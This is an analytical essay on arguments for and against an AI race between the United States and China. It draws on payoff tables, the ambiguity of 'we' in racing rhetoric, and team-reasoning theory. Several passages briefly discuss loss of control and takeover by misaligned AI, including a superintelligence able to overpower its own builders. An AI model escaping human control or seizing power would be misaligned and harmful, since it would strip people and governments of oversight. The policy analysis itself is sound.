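Two essays from 2024 did the most to spread the case for racing, according to Mateusz, who analyzed it for the research group Convergence Analysis. One is *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

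Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. Its forces were no larger than the Iraqi army, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead in superintelligence could be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

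Aschenbrenner also fears that a dictator's victory would be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might turn on them, but robot forces could be perfectly obedient. He says he doesn't know which values are right and wants to preserve a world in which people can still discover and correct their mistakes, so his case doesn't rest only on American values being better.

He takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and thinks it is greatest in a close race. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety at a critical moment, while a country with a two-month lead could not. The enmity model supports this part of his argument, since in that model a leader's safety rises with its lead. He expects a treaty to fail because each side would have so much to gain by breaking it first.

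The other essay, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in AI. As Mateusz describes it, the coalition would combine "robust military superiority" with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991," a lasting version of the West's position in the year the Soviet Union broke up.

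A more modest case for racing does not depend on anyone winning outright. In *AI Race*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, which end at a finish line, from indefinite ones, in which the aim is never to fall behind. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, was faster and had far more guns than any other battleship, but Germany could build dreadnoughts too. Neither country could gain a permanent lead, yet Germany feared attack whenever its fleet was weaker.

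Prasad and Welch argue that even a brief period of Chinese parity or superiority in AI could be dangerous. If China's leaders thought their position was about to worsen, they might act against Taiwan while they could. The historian Nicholas Mulder calls this pressure to act "temporal claustrophobia." Economic strength also matters, because the Allies' larger economies eventually overwhelmed the Axis in the Second World War, and AI may have a large effect on growth. Prasad and Welch make an exception if concerns about AI's existential safety become "overwhelming."

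Their historical examples can also support the opposite conclusion. Mulder's cases include Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they expected their country to become ever more dependent on it. A growing American lead in AI could put China's leaders under similar pressure. According to an editor's note in the article, navies before the First World War underinvested in submarines, so a country can keep up in the visible race and still neglect the weapons that turn out to matter.

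### Does racing add to the danger?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that Amodei's plan is against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Mateusz quotes the argument that this is a "suicide race," which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. That is Grace's second game, and it applies only if ruin is close to certain, so someone who thinks the chance is 10 or 20 percent needs a different argument against racing.

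*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the racers' own premises. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence. Unless it could keep up by stealing the technology, it would have reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which lagging countries regularly turned to direct military conflict.

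The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back if they expected to win, but the race would then have to be too close to leave time for safety. Katzke and Futerman thus challenge Aschenbrenner's hope for a comfortable lead, because a larger lead would give rivals a stronger reason to attack.

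The same premise implies that losing control of AI would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it. AI would also have to improve very suddenly to give its builder such an advantage before rivals could catch up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing should therefore put the risk of losing control higher, though they do not estimate how likely it is.

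They call the race a stag hunt because of these dangers. The payoff table in their paper doesn't fit this description, because its numbers make cooperation better whatever the rival does. Swapping the 2 and the 0 gives the game they describe. With that correction, a country needs to be only about 11 percent sure of its rival's restraint for holding back to be the better choice. The figure depends on how much better mutual restraint is assumed to be than a race, but it illustrates their claim that inspections far from perfect could still be good enough.

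In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine how racing would affect safety research. If racing doubled the speed of development, AI systems at each level of capability would be available for half as long before better ones replaced them, so researchers would have half as long to learn from each. Defenders of racing can reply that safety research needs advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay it too. But a slower pace would still give researchers more time with each generation of systems.

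Tests for dangerous capabilities are also of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping when a system fails them. Even perfect control over AI would prevent only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines under competitive pressure. Preventing several of these requires laws or diplomatic agreements, which cannot be sped up the way research can.

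Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change a payoff table one step at a time. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. The added dangers lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1. Doubts about the winner's advantage lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, and they say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. However, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only at the last step, where the benefits of cooperation and deterrence raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

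The final table therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation or deterrence can work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are cautious about deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. It might buy time, but it could also lead to war, and it would become harder to enforce if advanced AI needed fewer large data centers over time. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, though whether China is racing at all is a separate dispute.

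Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine several of these considerations in one model. In their preprint, which has not been through peer review, two countries each choose to race or to pause. The result depends on the gap between them, the value of winning, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. The countries can end up in four situations:

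- Both pause, because the cost of a disaster is very high.
- Both race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a disaster. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both racing and both pausing are stable, so the result depends on trust.
- The leader pauses because it can probably win anyway, while the other country races to catch up.

The last case is a problem for a leader that hopes to use its lead to work on safety, because its caution can give the follower a chance to overtake it. In contrast, pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions when it is less certain that superintelligence is possible, or when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

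Roussel and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, partly because in large surveys between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But opinions about advanced AI in general are a loose guide to the risk from one hurried project. In Grace's game, a 15 percent risk would make mutual restraint an equilibrium only if ruin meant a loss of more than 50, five times the loss from being conquered. At that level of risk, a government's decision depends as much on how bad it thinks extinction would be as on the probability.

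A government might also know the risk and accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. It compares several powers each taking this gamble to "global Russian roulette."

### How much would the winner gain, and for how long?

The value of winning matters most when a rival might hold back. If a lone builder in Grace's game gained 3 instead of 10, and ruin still meant a loss of 10, building alone would be in its interest only if the chance of ruin were below about 15 percent, down from about 45 percent. Critics of racing therefore ask whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and how long it would last.

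Advanced AI might let a country dominate rivals that have only today's systems, but not rivals a few months behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15, but no single step up would be decisive. A rival could also stay close by stealing the leader's models. They report that AI companies generally rate 2 or 3 on a five-point security scale, where 5 means a company can keep out the most capable governments.

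In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, May 2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, without explaining how it worked. But the release proved that the approach could work, which showed competitors where to put their effort. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own.

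Rivals can also copy a model by distillation, training a new model on its answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If a leader's progress helps its followers this much, speeding up may widen the lead only briefly and bring dangerous systems sooner for everyone.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries and companies have kept technological leads for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical know-how that are hard to copy. A country that wanted a lasting lead in AI might therefore do better to invest in chips and electricity than to release its next model sooner.

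The strongest argument that a lead in AI could last is based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which do the same in turn. Aschenbrenner thinks this could make a lead of only months decisive. Arbel and Tokson doubt it because they expect diminishing returns, shortages of chips and power, and rivals whose systems soon begin improving themselves too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the faster AI improves, the harder it is to control, so the leading country might not end up with the advantage. These objections don't rule out a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their own doubts inconclusive, since better algorithms might allow fast progress even if returns from data and computing power diminish.

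A winner would also have to decide what to do with its lead. The essayist Gwern asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China. It could hack or bomb Chinese projects, offer China a license, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and thinks that without them the victory would be temporary. He makes the same criticism of the Manhattan Project, which continued after it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb program. Its success made the Soviet Union want its own bomb.

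Aschenbrenner would have the United States use its lead to enforce safety rules on other countries and offer them peaceful uses of the technology in return, as it did with nuclear power. But the United States was the only nuclear power for just four years, and the later rules against the spread of nuclear weapons did not disarm the Soviet Union. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They say supporters of racing should tell the public if this is what they mean by winning.

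Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to control it. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a weak comparison because outsiders have had little to gain by subduing it, but it shows that the harm a stronger side is willing to do matters as much as its weapons. The drones Aschenbrenner describes might disable China's missiles without giving the United States any acceptable way to govern China.

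Mateusz also notes that AI could be powerful enough to destabilize civilization without reliably giving either country control over the other. A race would then still carry much of the danger, but the winner would gain little. Two countries that both expected a decisive advantage might instead end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons.

These doubts don't fully answer Prasad and Welch, who never assume that anyone will win for good. If the aim is to avoid being behind at a dangerous moment, even a short lead has some value. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having, but argue that the government should weigh it against the drawbacks, as it does when it regulates drugs or power plants. In an indefinite race, the leader can also never safely slow down, so the risks keep adding up.

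### How bad would a rival's victory be?

The harm from losing matters most when a rival is already racing. In Grace's original game, a rival's victory lowers the loser's payoff by 10, and joining a race the rival has started is worthwhile as long as the chance of ruin is below 90 percent. If the rival's victory lowered the payoff by 2, joining would be worthwhile only below 50 percent. If it lowered the payoff by 1 or less, joining would never be worthwhile, because building also lowers the builder's payoff by 1.

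Grace recounts suggesting to friends that people from any country might have a similar chance of creating a good future if they had vast intelligence at their disposal. Her friends replied that a more foolish winner could lock in values it had not thought through, and would be less likely to use other people's safety ideas. Even a small difference in values could matter enormously if the winner's choices were permanent. Aschenbrenner finds a Chinese victory intolerable because of this permanence.

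But an American victory might not preserve democracy either. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower other countries could also overpower the rest of the country that built it. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would be well placed to stage a coup. A hurried, secret project would leave little chance to set up safeguards against this. The less confident Americans can be that their own winner would remain accountable, the less reason they have to run a high risk of ruin to keep China from winning.

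Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which their assumptions do favor building. Suppose the United States estimates that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that cares only about its own survival and considers the two outcomes equally bad will build.

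If China's project has the same 10 percent risk of loss of control, building becomes the worse choice for the United States once it regards extinction as more than two and a quarter times as bad as Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton made a similar comparison when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

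## Who is "we" in "if we slow down, they will win"?

Arthur Compton weighed a Nazi victory against the end of humanity, while the government in Katzke and Futerman's example weighed only its own survival. The result of such a comparison depends on whose losses are counted, and people who say "we" often don't specify whose they are counting.

Grace complains about this in a part of her 2022 essay headed "'We' are not the US, 'we' are not the AI safety community." She takes up two common worries. One is that if "we" try to slow down AI, the other side might win. The other is that if "we" ask for regulation, "our" relationships with AI companies might suffer. She thinks people who talk this way usually have one of four groups in mind:

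- the AI safety community, meaning the people who work on reducing AI's dangers
- the United States
- themselves
- themselves and their readers

These groups include few of the world's people, and they aren't necessarily the ones a speaker can influence most. Grace argues that speakers settle on one of these groups without noticing and then consider only what that group can do. If that group has no good options, they conclude that nobody does.

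In her clearest example, some members of the safety community opposed campaigning for a slowdown because their friends at AI companies would feel betrayed. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected that a push for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites." Grace replies that only the safety community could commit this betrayal, and that the many other people with a stake in AI could campaign without betraying anyone. The companies might still blame the safety community if they suspected it of organizing the campaign, which is a reason to be careful about who campaigns. But Byrnes's worry gives outsiders no reason to stay quiet.

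In Grace's other example, the United States would pass laws to reduce the risks of AI, but doesn't dare to because China would rush ahead. An American who thinks only about American options would conclude that nothing can be done. But if this is the situation, China is in an excellent position, because it could propose that both countries slow down and the United States would agree. Somebody could point this out to people in China.

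The example works only if the Americans mean what they say. A government that would prefer to race while the other side slows down, as in a prisoner's dilemma, might find another excuse or accept the deal and cheat. A Chinese offer would at least test the American claim. It would also raise suspicion, since Chinese companies are still catching up and would benefit if the leading companies waited. The Chinese experts who spoke to Global Times were similarly suspicious of American calls to slow down.

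One reply to Grace is that Americans have more influence in Washington than in Beijing. She accepts that being in the United States probably makes its government more likely to listen, but "not infinitely much." She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred wrote back. That shows it is easy enough to make contact, but getting a reply from a researcher is much easier than changing government policy.

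She also points out that countries with very different cultures have been cautious about the same technologies. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, and China imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies there. AI offers quicker commercial and military rewards than cloning, so countries may find it harder to be as cautious about it.

### Including the audience, or leaving it out

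Linguists call "we" inclusive when it covers the people addressed, as in "Shall we have lunch?", and exclusive when it leaves them out, as in "We'll call you when your car is ready." Some languages have a separate word for each. In Hokkien, spoken in southeastern China and Taiwan, *lán* includes the listener and *goán* doesn't. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2022), in *Who's in, who's out?*, note that such distinctions are common in eastern Asia and nearly universal in Australia, but standard German and English lack them.

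An American executive who tells senators that "we will fall behind" may mean the company, which excludes the senators, or the country, which includes them. A Hokkien speaker would have to choose, because Hokkien has different words for a "we" that includes the listener and one that doesn't. Even an inclusive "we" could mean the country, the democratic world or humanity, since the senators belong to all three.

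Rehbein and Ruppenhofer argue that speakers exploit this ambiguity. They imagine a German chancellor saying "We welcome all refugees." They expect a listener who favors liberal immigration to take "we" to mean the country, and an opponent to take it to mean only the government. They haven't tested this prediction, but it suggests how one sentence could please supporters without committing opponents to anything.

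In *Who is we?*, Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer (2022) classified 1,163 uses of "we," "us" and "our" in 36 speeches to the German parliament to find out whom politicians mean by these words.

| Whom the speaker meant | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| The country | 35% |
| Parliament | 26% |
| The government | 14% |
| The speaker's party | 9% |
| A body such as the EU or NATO | 7% |
| Anyone else, or people in general | 9% |

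Members of the two governing parties used these words 31 to 33 times per thousand words, compared with 14 to 23 for the opposition parties. Rehbein and colleagues think this makes sense because governing politicians have the most groups to speak for. The head of an AI company can similarly speak as the company, the industry, the country or the human race.

An ambiguous "we" is useful to anyone addressing a mixed audience. Rehbein and colleagues quote an earlier researcher, Allen, who called this a "scattergun effect": "shoot broadly enough and you'll hit something." The linguist Jukka Tyrkkö found that politicians' use of pronouns changed notably around the 1920s, just after broadcasting began, and Rehbein and colleagues describe the change as a move from "I" toward "we." *Uncovering the secret life of We-pronouns in the German parliament* examined 349,783 speeches from 1949 to 2021 and found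 that members who said "we" more were more likely to win re-election, though this doesn't establish that the word itself wins votes.

The group that "we" refers to can also change while a speaker or writer is using the word. *National deixis in the media*, a study of news language in Scotland, calls this the "wandering 'we'." In Scottish news, the nation that "we" refers to is sometimes Scotland and sometimes Britain.

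### Cruz, Schumer, Wang and the White House

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has made an argument for racing that doesn't use the word "we." In May 2025, as Arbel and Tokson quote him in Lawfare, he said that the way to "beat China in the AI race" was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with "European style regulations." He doesn't say who would do the outracing. Private developers would do it and get the lighter rules, while the victory over China would belong to the whole country.

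When Schumer warns that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere," "we" means America. He lists the economy, the military, science and education as areas where it would fall behind. One can doubt that a lag in AI would do so much damage, but his use of "we" doesn't weaken the argument.

Alexandr Wang uses "we" less consistently. He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that Wang was taking out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post on January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. In it, Wang told the president that "America must win the AI war" and directed readers to a letter, which Scale AI also published on its website.

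In the letter, Wang uses "we" to mean the United States ("we are in a new kind of technological arms race"), Scale ("we've also brought that same expertise" to the Department of Defense) and the US government ("not only are we spending less, we're not investing well"). He says the government puts roughly 90 percent of its AI investment into algorithms, while leading technology companies put about 60 percent into computing power, 30 percent into data and 10 percent into algorithms. He advises the government to outspend China and to divide the money more as companies do. This would increase public spending on data, which Scale sold.

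Wang uses "we" to mean the country when describing the danger, the company when describing its expertise, and the government when discussing its budget. A reader who doesn't notice these shifts can easily mistake a supplier's recommendation for the nation's own view, though Wang may be right about how the government should spend its money.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race," also uses "we" for several different groups. The plan says "just like we won the space race," where "we" is a nation that includes many people born after the Moon landing. In the same sentence, the side that must win is larger: "the United States and its allies." Later, "we" is the Trump administration, which "will continue to reject radical climate dogma." "Our" also covers companies' property, as in "our advanced semiconductors" and "our models."

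In the plan, allies are supposed to win the race alongside the United States, but the plan also calls for American AI to be the worldwide standard and aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology." A French or South Korean developer that hoped to sell its own models would therefore be counted as both a winner of the race and a customer of American companies.

The White House also says on its web page for the plan that it wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment." Yet much of that innovation belongs to private companies. The plan lets developers decide whether to release a model openly, and it encourages open models, which anyone in the world can download.

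### Putting a name in place of "we"

*Who Are We?*, a study of language and impartiality in BBC radio journalism, quotes BBC guidelines that told journalists to avoid "our" when they meant British: "We are not Britain, we are the BBC." A reader can test an argument about AI in the same way, by replacing every "we" with the name of a group and checking which statements are still true.

Arbel and Tokson quote a racing argument from a technology lobbyist, who said that "We're in a race with China to lead the future of artificial intelligence" and that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." The lobbyist was referring to the regulation of AI by individual American states, which Congress was considering blocking for ten years.

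| "We" means | Is it in a race with China? | Would state laws slow it down? |
|---|---|---|
| An American AI company | Yes, with Chinese companies | Yes, if complying takes time and money |
| The US government | Yes, by its own account | Only if its suppliers slow down |
| Americans | Only through their country and its companies | Some might get new products later |
| The democracies | Some are, but they also compete with one another | Only companies that sell in those states |
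| Humanity | No, since it includes China | No |

Both statements make the most sense if "we" means the company. On that reading, the lobbyist has given a good reason for AI companies to dislike state laws. But only Congress could block those laws, and it is supposed to act for Americans in general. Americans would lose whatever protection the laws offered and gain whatever came of faster AI development. The lobbyist's statements don't compare that loss with that gain.

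Arbel and Tokson themselves argue for restraint when they write that building superintelligent systems "before we understand how to make them reliably safe" would be "collective suicide with extra steps."

| "We" means | Does it lack this understanding? | Would it decide to build? | Would it suffer the disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The US government | Yes | It could fund, allow or forbid the project | Yes |
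| Americans | Yes | Only indirectly, as voters and customers | Yes |
| The democracies | Yes | They have no common way to decide | Yes |
| Humanity | Yes | No | Yes |

If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, then no group knows, so Arbel and Tokson's premise holds whichever group "we" refers to. Someone who thinks a particular company does know would dispute the whole left side of the table. The phrase "collective suicide" is less accurate, because people who commit suicide choose to die, whereas a few companies and governments would make this choice and everyone else would be their victims.

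The premise would also stop being true of everyone if one company learned how to make its own systems safe. "We understand" would then be true only of that company, and its competitors' systems could still kill everyone, including its staff. As the group meant by "we" grows, the statements in the lobbyist's argument become less true, while those in Arbel and Tokson's stay true but describe a group that is less able to make a decision.

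### From lost sales to lost freedom

The most serious error occurs when a premise is true of one group and the conclusion is about another. A simple version runs as follows:

1. If we accept strict safety rules, we will lose market share to Chinese competitors.
2. If we fall behind China in AI, we will lose our freedom.
3. Therefore, if we accept strict safety rules, we will lose our freedom.

The conclusion seems to follow only because "we" refers both to companies, which would lose market share, and to the nation, which would lose its freedom. Logicians call this mistake equivocation. The argument needs another premise, that the companies' lost sales would give China enough of a military lead to threaten the United States. Someone could defend that premise with Prasad and Welch's point that economic strength decides long wars. But an American company could lose foreign customers to a cheaper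 Chinese chatbot while the American military still had the best models.

"They" is also ambiguous. It may refer to a Chinese company that wins customers or to the Chinese government. People would lose their freedom to that government only if it used AI for conquest or coercion.

A rule that hurts a company can make the public freer. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that if the United States held back work on technologies like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." Facebook would have lost ground in a business, but a restriction could mean more privacy and less surveillance for the people whose faces a system might identify.

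Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells AI to militaries, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Taken literally, his "we" can only be companies and their shareholders, since most Americans own no AI. The investor Marc Andreessen was clearer when he feared that China would gain global dominance and "we — the United States and the West — do not." Because he names the group, a reader can ask whether Europeans would share in an American victory or merely have a different dominant power. (Companies' reasons for using such language are a separate matter from whether their arguments hold.)

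Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, finds "something like a royal 'we'" in a Washington Post article by Sam Altman, who uses the word for both himself and the United States. She replies that the "us" does not depend on any particular AI company. The Manhattan Project and the Cold War made physics a national undertaking, and physicists who wanted to do things their own way had to fall in line or leave. An American victory in AI could likewise leave out OpenAI. Werner takes the competition with China seriously, believing that AI is too powerful for rivals to be allowed an advantage, but she still objects to Altman's "we."

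Advocates of restraint can make the same mistake. Someone might tell one company's staff, "We will all die if this goes wrong, so we should stop." The first "we" means humanity, but the second means only the staff. The argument needs a premise about what would happen after the staff stopped, because humanity might be no safer if their competitors carried on at the same speed.

### In defense of the shorthand

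Nobody can name every group in every sentence, and people generally don't need to. Grammarians consider it normal to use "we" for a whole nation or party, and this was the most common use in the German speeches. The two researchers who labeled those speeches agreed closely about when "we" meant the country, with an agreement score of 92 out of 100, compared with 59 to 67 for people in general, a social group or particular individuals. This supports the view that listeners usually understand a national "we." It is weaker evidence about deliberate ambiguity, because the labelers had to choose a single meaning each time and were study authors themselves.

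Advisers have another reason to say "we." They have to address their advice to someone who can act on it, and an analyst in Washington works for or has access to the American government. That analyst can reasonably ask what the United States should do given what China is likely to do. Grace's criticism still applies if the analyst treats China's behavior as fixed, because the United States could try to change that behavior by proposing a deal or by telling Chinese officials that an offer from them would succeed.

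Citizens also largely share their country's fate. If the United States lost a war or came under foreign domination, Americans who had never used AI or had voted against the government would suffer too. Vance expresses this fear with his image of Americans "all enslaved." This shared fate gives a company's employees, its critics and the president a common interest, whereas a business's customers have no such interest in its profits.

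Chinese domination of the United States would mainly harm Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's people, while human extinction would kill everyone, including the Chinese. If "we" means Americans, either disaster would strike the whole group, but if "we" means humanity, extinction is much the larger disaster, unless one expects, as Aschenbrenner does, that a dictatorship with superintelligence would rule the world permanently. People who argue for racing often compare the two disasters without making clear which group they mean.

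Saying "we" is harmless when the group can act, bears the result and stays the same throughout the argument. A company's directors meet all three conditions when they say, "If we delay this product, we will lose customers." So does a president who tells the cabinet, "If we cut the defense budget, we will be less secure," as long as "we" means the country and the government can act for it. "If we restrict chip exports, we will lose sales" does not meet them, because the government would impose the restriction and chipmakers would lose the sales. In "We must stop before we lose control of AI," "we" can mean humanity both times, but humanity has no way of deciding to stop. Whether a speaker has the authority to act or speak for a country is a further question, as is whether thinking as a group changes what it is rational to do.

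Naming each group can often repair an argument that fails. The usual racing argument then becomes that if American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the US government may lose a military lead, which could leave Americans less secure. This version is less stirring, but readers can dispute each step separately. For example, ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese labs depend on American progress concerns the developers, while doubts about how long a lead would last concern the government. An argument for restraint would have to name the developers who should stop, the authority that could hold them to it, and the people who would be safer if only those developers stopped.

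## Does asking "what should we do?" change what is rational?

In a prisoner's dilemma, "What should I do?" and "What should we do?" have different answers. Each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but the two together do best if both are careful. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether asking what "we" should do can make it rational for one side to be careful.

### When each does better and all do worse

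In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) called such conflicts "Each-We Dilemmas." They can arise under theories that give different people different aims. In such a dilemma, if everyone does what best achieves their own aims, everyone's aims are achieved less well than if no one had done so. Every prisoner's dilemma is an each-we dilemma for the self-interest theory, which holds that each person should do whatever is best for themselves.

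Parfit argues that the self-interest theory does not refute itself, even though people who cooperate end up better off than people who don't. Cooperators could tell an egoist that cooperation is better even in self-interested terms, but Parfit answers: "We do better, but each does worse." Each cooperator gives up something that would have been better for them, and gains only because the others gave it up too. An egoist choosing a code of conduct for schools to teach everyone should vote against egoism. But the self-interest theory is about how an individual should act, and it succeeds at that level.

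However, people who act only on their present desires can use the same defense. Egoists criticize them for doing worse over their whole lives, even though at each moment they do what best achieves their current aims. A moralist can similarly object that egoists do worse as a group, even though each does what is best for himself or herself. Egoists who think that doing worse over time refutes the present-desire view have to explain why doing worse as a group doesn't refute their own.

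Unselfish people can face each-we dilemmas too. In one of Parfit's cases, two parents who cannot communicate can each save their own child from a harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child is better off if that parent saves it from the lesser harm. But if both parents do this, both children suffer the greater harm, when they could have suffered only the lesser one. Parfit's list of people to whom we have special duties includes fellow citizens and "those whom we represent." Two heads of government who each put their own people first could therefore leave both peoples worse off, even if neither leader is acting out of self-interest.

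Parfit notes that these dilemmas cannot arise if a theory gives everyone the same aim, such as making the world as good as possible. But people with the same aim may still fail to achieve it.

### Hi-Lo

Game theorists use a game called Hi-Lo to show this. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating, and they do well only if their choices match.

| | Other player chooses High | Other player chooses Low |
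|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nearly everyone thinks it is obvious that both players should choose High, but standard game theory does not imply this. Under the theory, each player should choose the best reply to what the other is likely to do. If q is the probability that the other player will choose High, the expected payoff is 2q for High and 1 − q for Low. High is therefore better only if q is above one-third, and a player who is confident that the other will choose Low should also choose Low.

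Assuming that both players are rational, and that both know it, doesn't determine q. A rational player chooses High if they expect the other to, but the other player's choice depends on what that player expects the first to do. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria, so best-reply reasoning cannot rule out Low.

A player could treat the other's choice as a coin toss, which makes High worth 1 on average and Low worth 0.5, but this assumes that the other player chooses at random rather than rationally. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, find it unsatisfactory to explain such a simple choice by assuming that people reason imperfectly. They suspect the problem is the question each player asks.

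### Reasoning as a team

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning, in which people ask which combination of actions is best for the group and then do their part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose High, so each chooses High without first having to predict the other's choice.

In its simplest form, the theory requires both players to identify with the pair, that is, to think of it as a single agent with one objective. Each must also know that the other does this, know that the other knows it, and so on. There must be a single best combination of actions, or the players wouldn't know which part to play.

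The same reasoning favors being careful in a prisoner's dilemma if the pair does best when both are careful. This seems to contradict the valid argument that each player should rush. Gold and Sugden reply that the argument for rushing rests on the premise that I am an agent pursuing my goals, while the argument for being careful rests on the premise that we are a single agent pursuing ours. People can feel drawn to both premises at once, but they cannot reason from both at once. They also cannot use instrumental reasoning to choose between them, because it only finds the best means to a given goal.

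Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how a person comes to take one view or the other. In *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Gold and Sugden edited after his death, Bacharach says it depends on framing, meaning the concepts a person uses to think about a situation. He compares the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Players tend to see a problem "for us" if they notice that both would gain from cooperating, and a problem "for me" if they notice that the other could double-cross them. On this account, people don't decide which frame comes to mind.

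Sugden thinks people do have a choice about whether to accept team reasoning as a way of making decisions. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning* that, in Sugden's view, they need some confidence that the others also see themselves as members of the team, but can reject team reasoning even when they have that confidence.

### Being careful with an uncertain partner

In real life, players rarely know how their partners are thinking, so Bacharach gave each player a probability, w, of reasoning as a team member. A team reasoner must choose a plan knowing that the other player may not follow it, and this can change which plan is best.

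| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, −2 | 2, 2 |

Suppose that the pair's objective is the highest total payoff, and that anyone who doesn't reason as a team member rushes. The total is 6 if both are careful, 2 if only one is, and 4 if both rush. Under the careful plan, every team reasoner is careful. Both players are then careful with probability w², exactly one is careful with probability 2w(1 − w), and both rush with probability (1 − w)². The expected total is

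6w² + 2 × 2w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)² = 6w² − 4w + 4.

If team reasoners plan to rush, the total is always 4. The careful plan is therefore better only if 6w² > 4w, that is, if w is above 2/3. A plan for only one of them to be careful has an expected total of 4 − 2w, so it is never the best.

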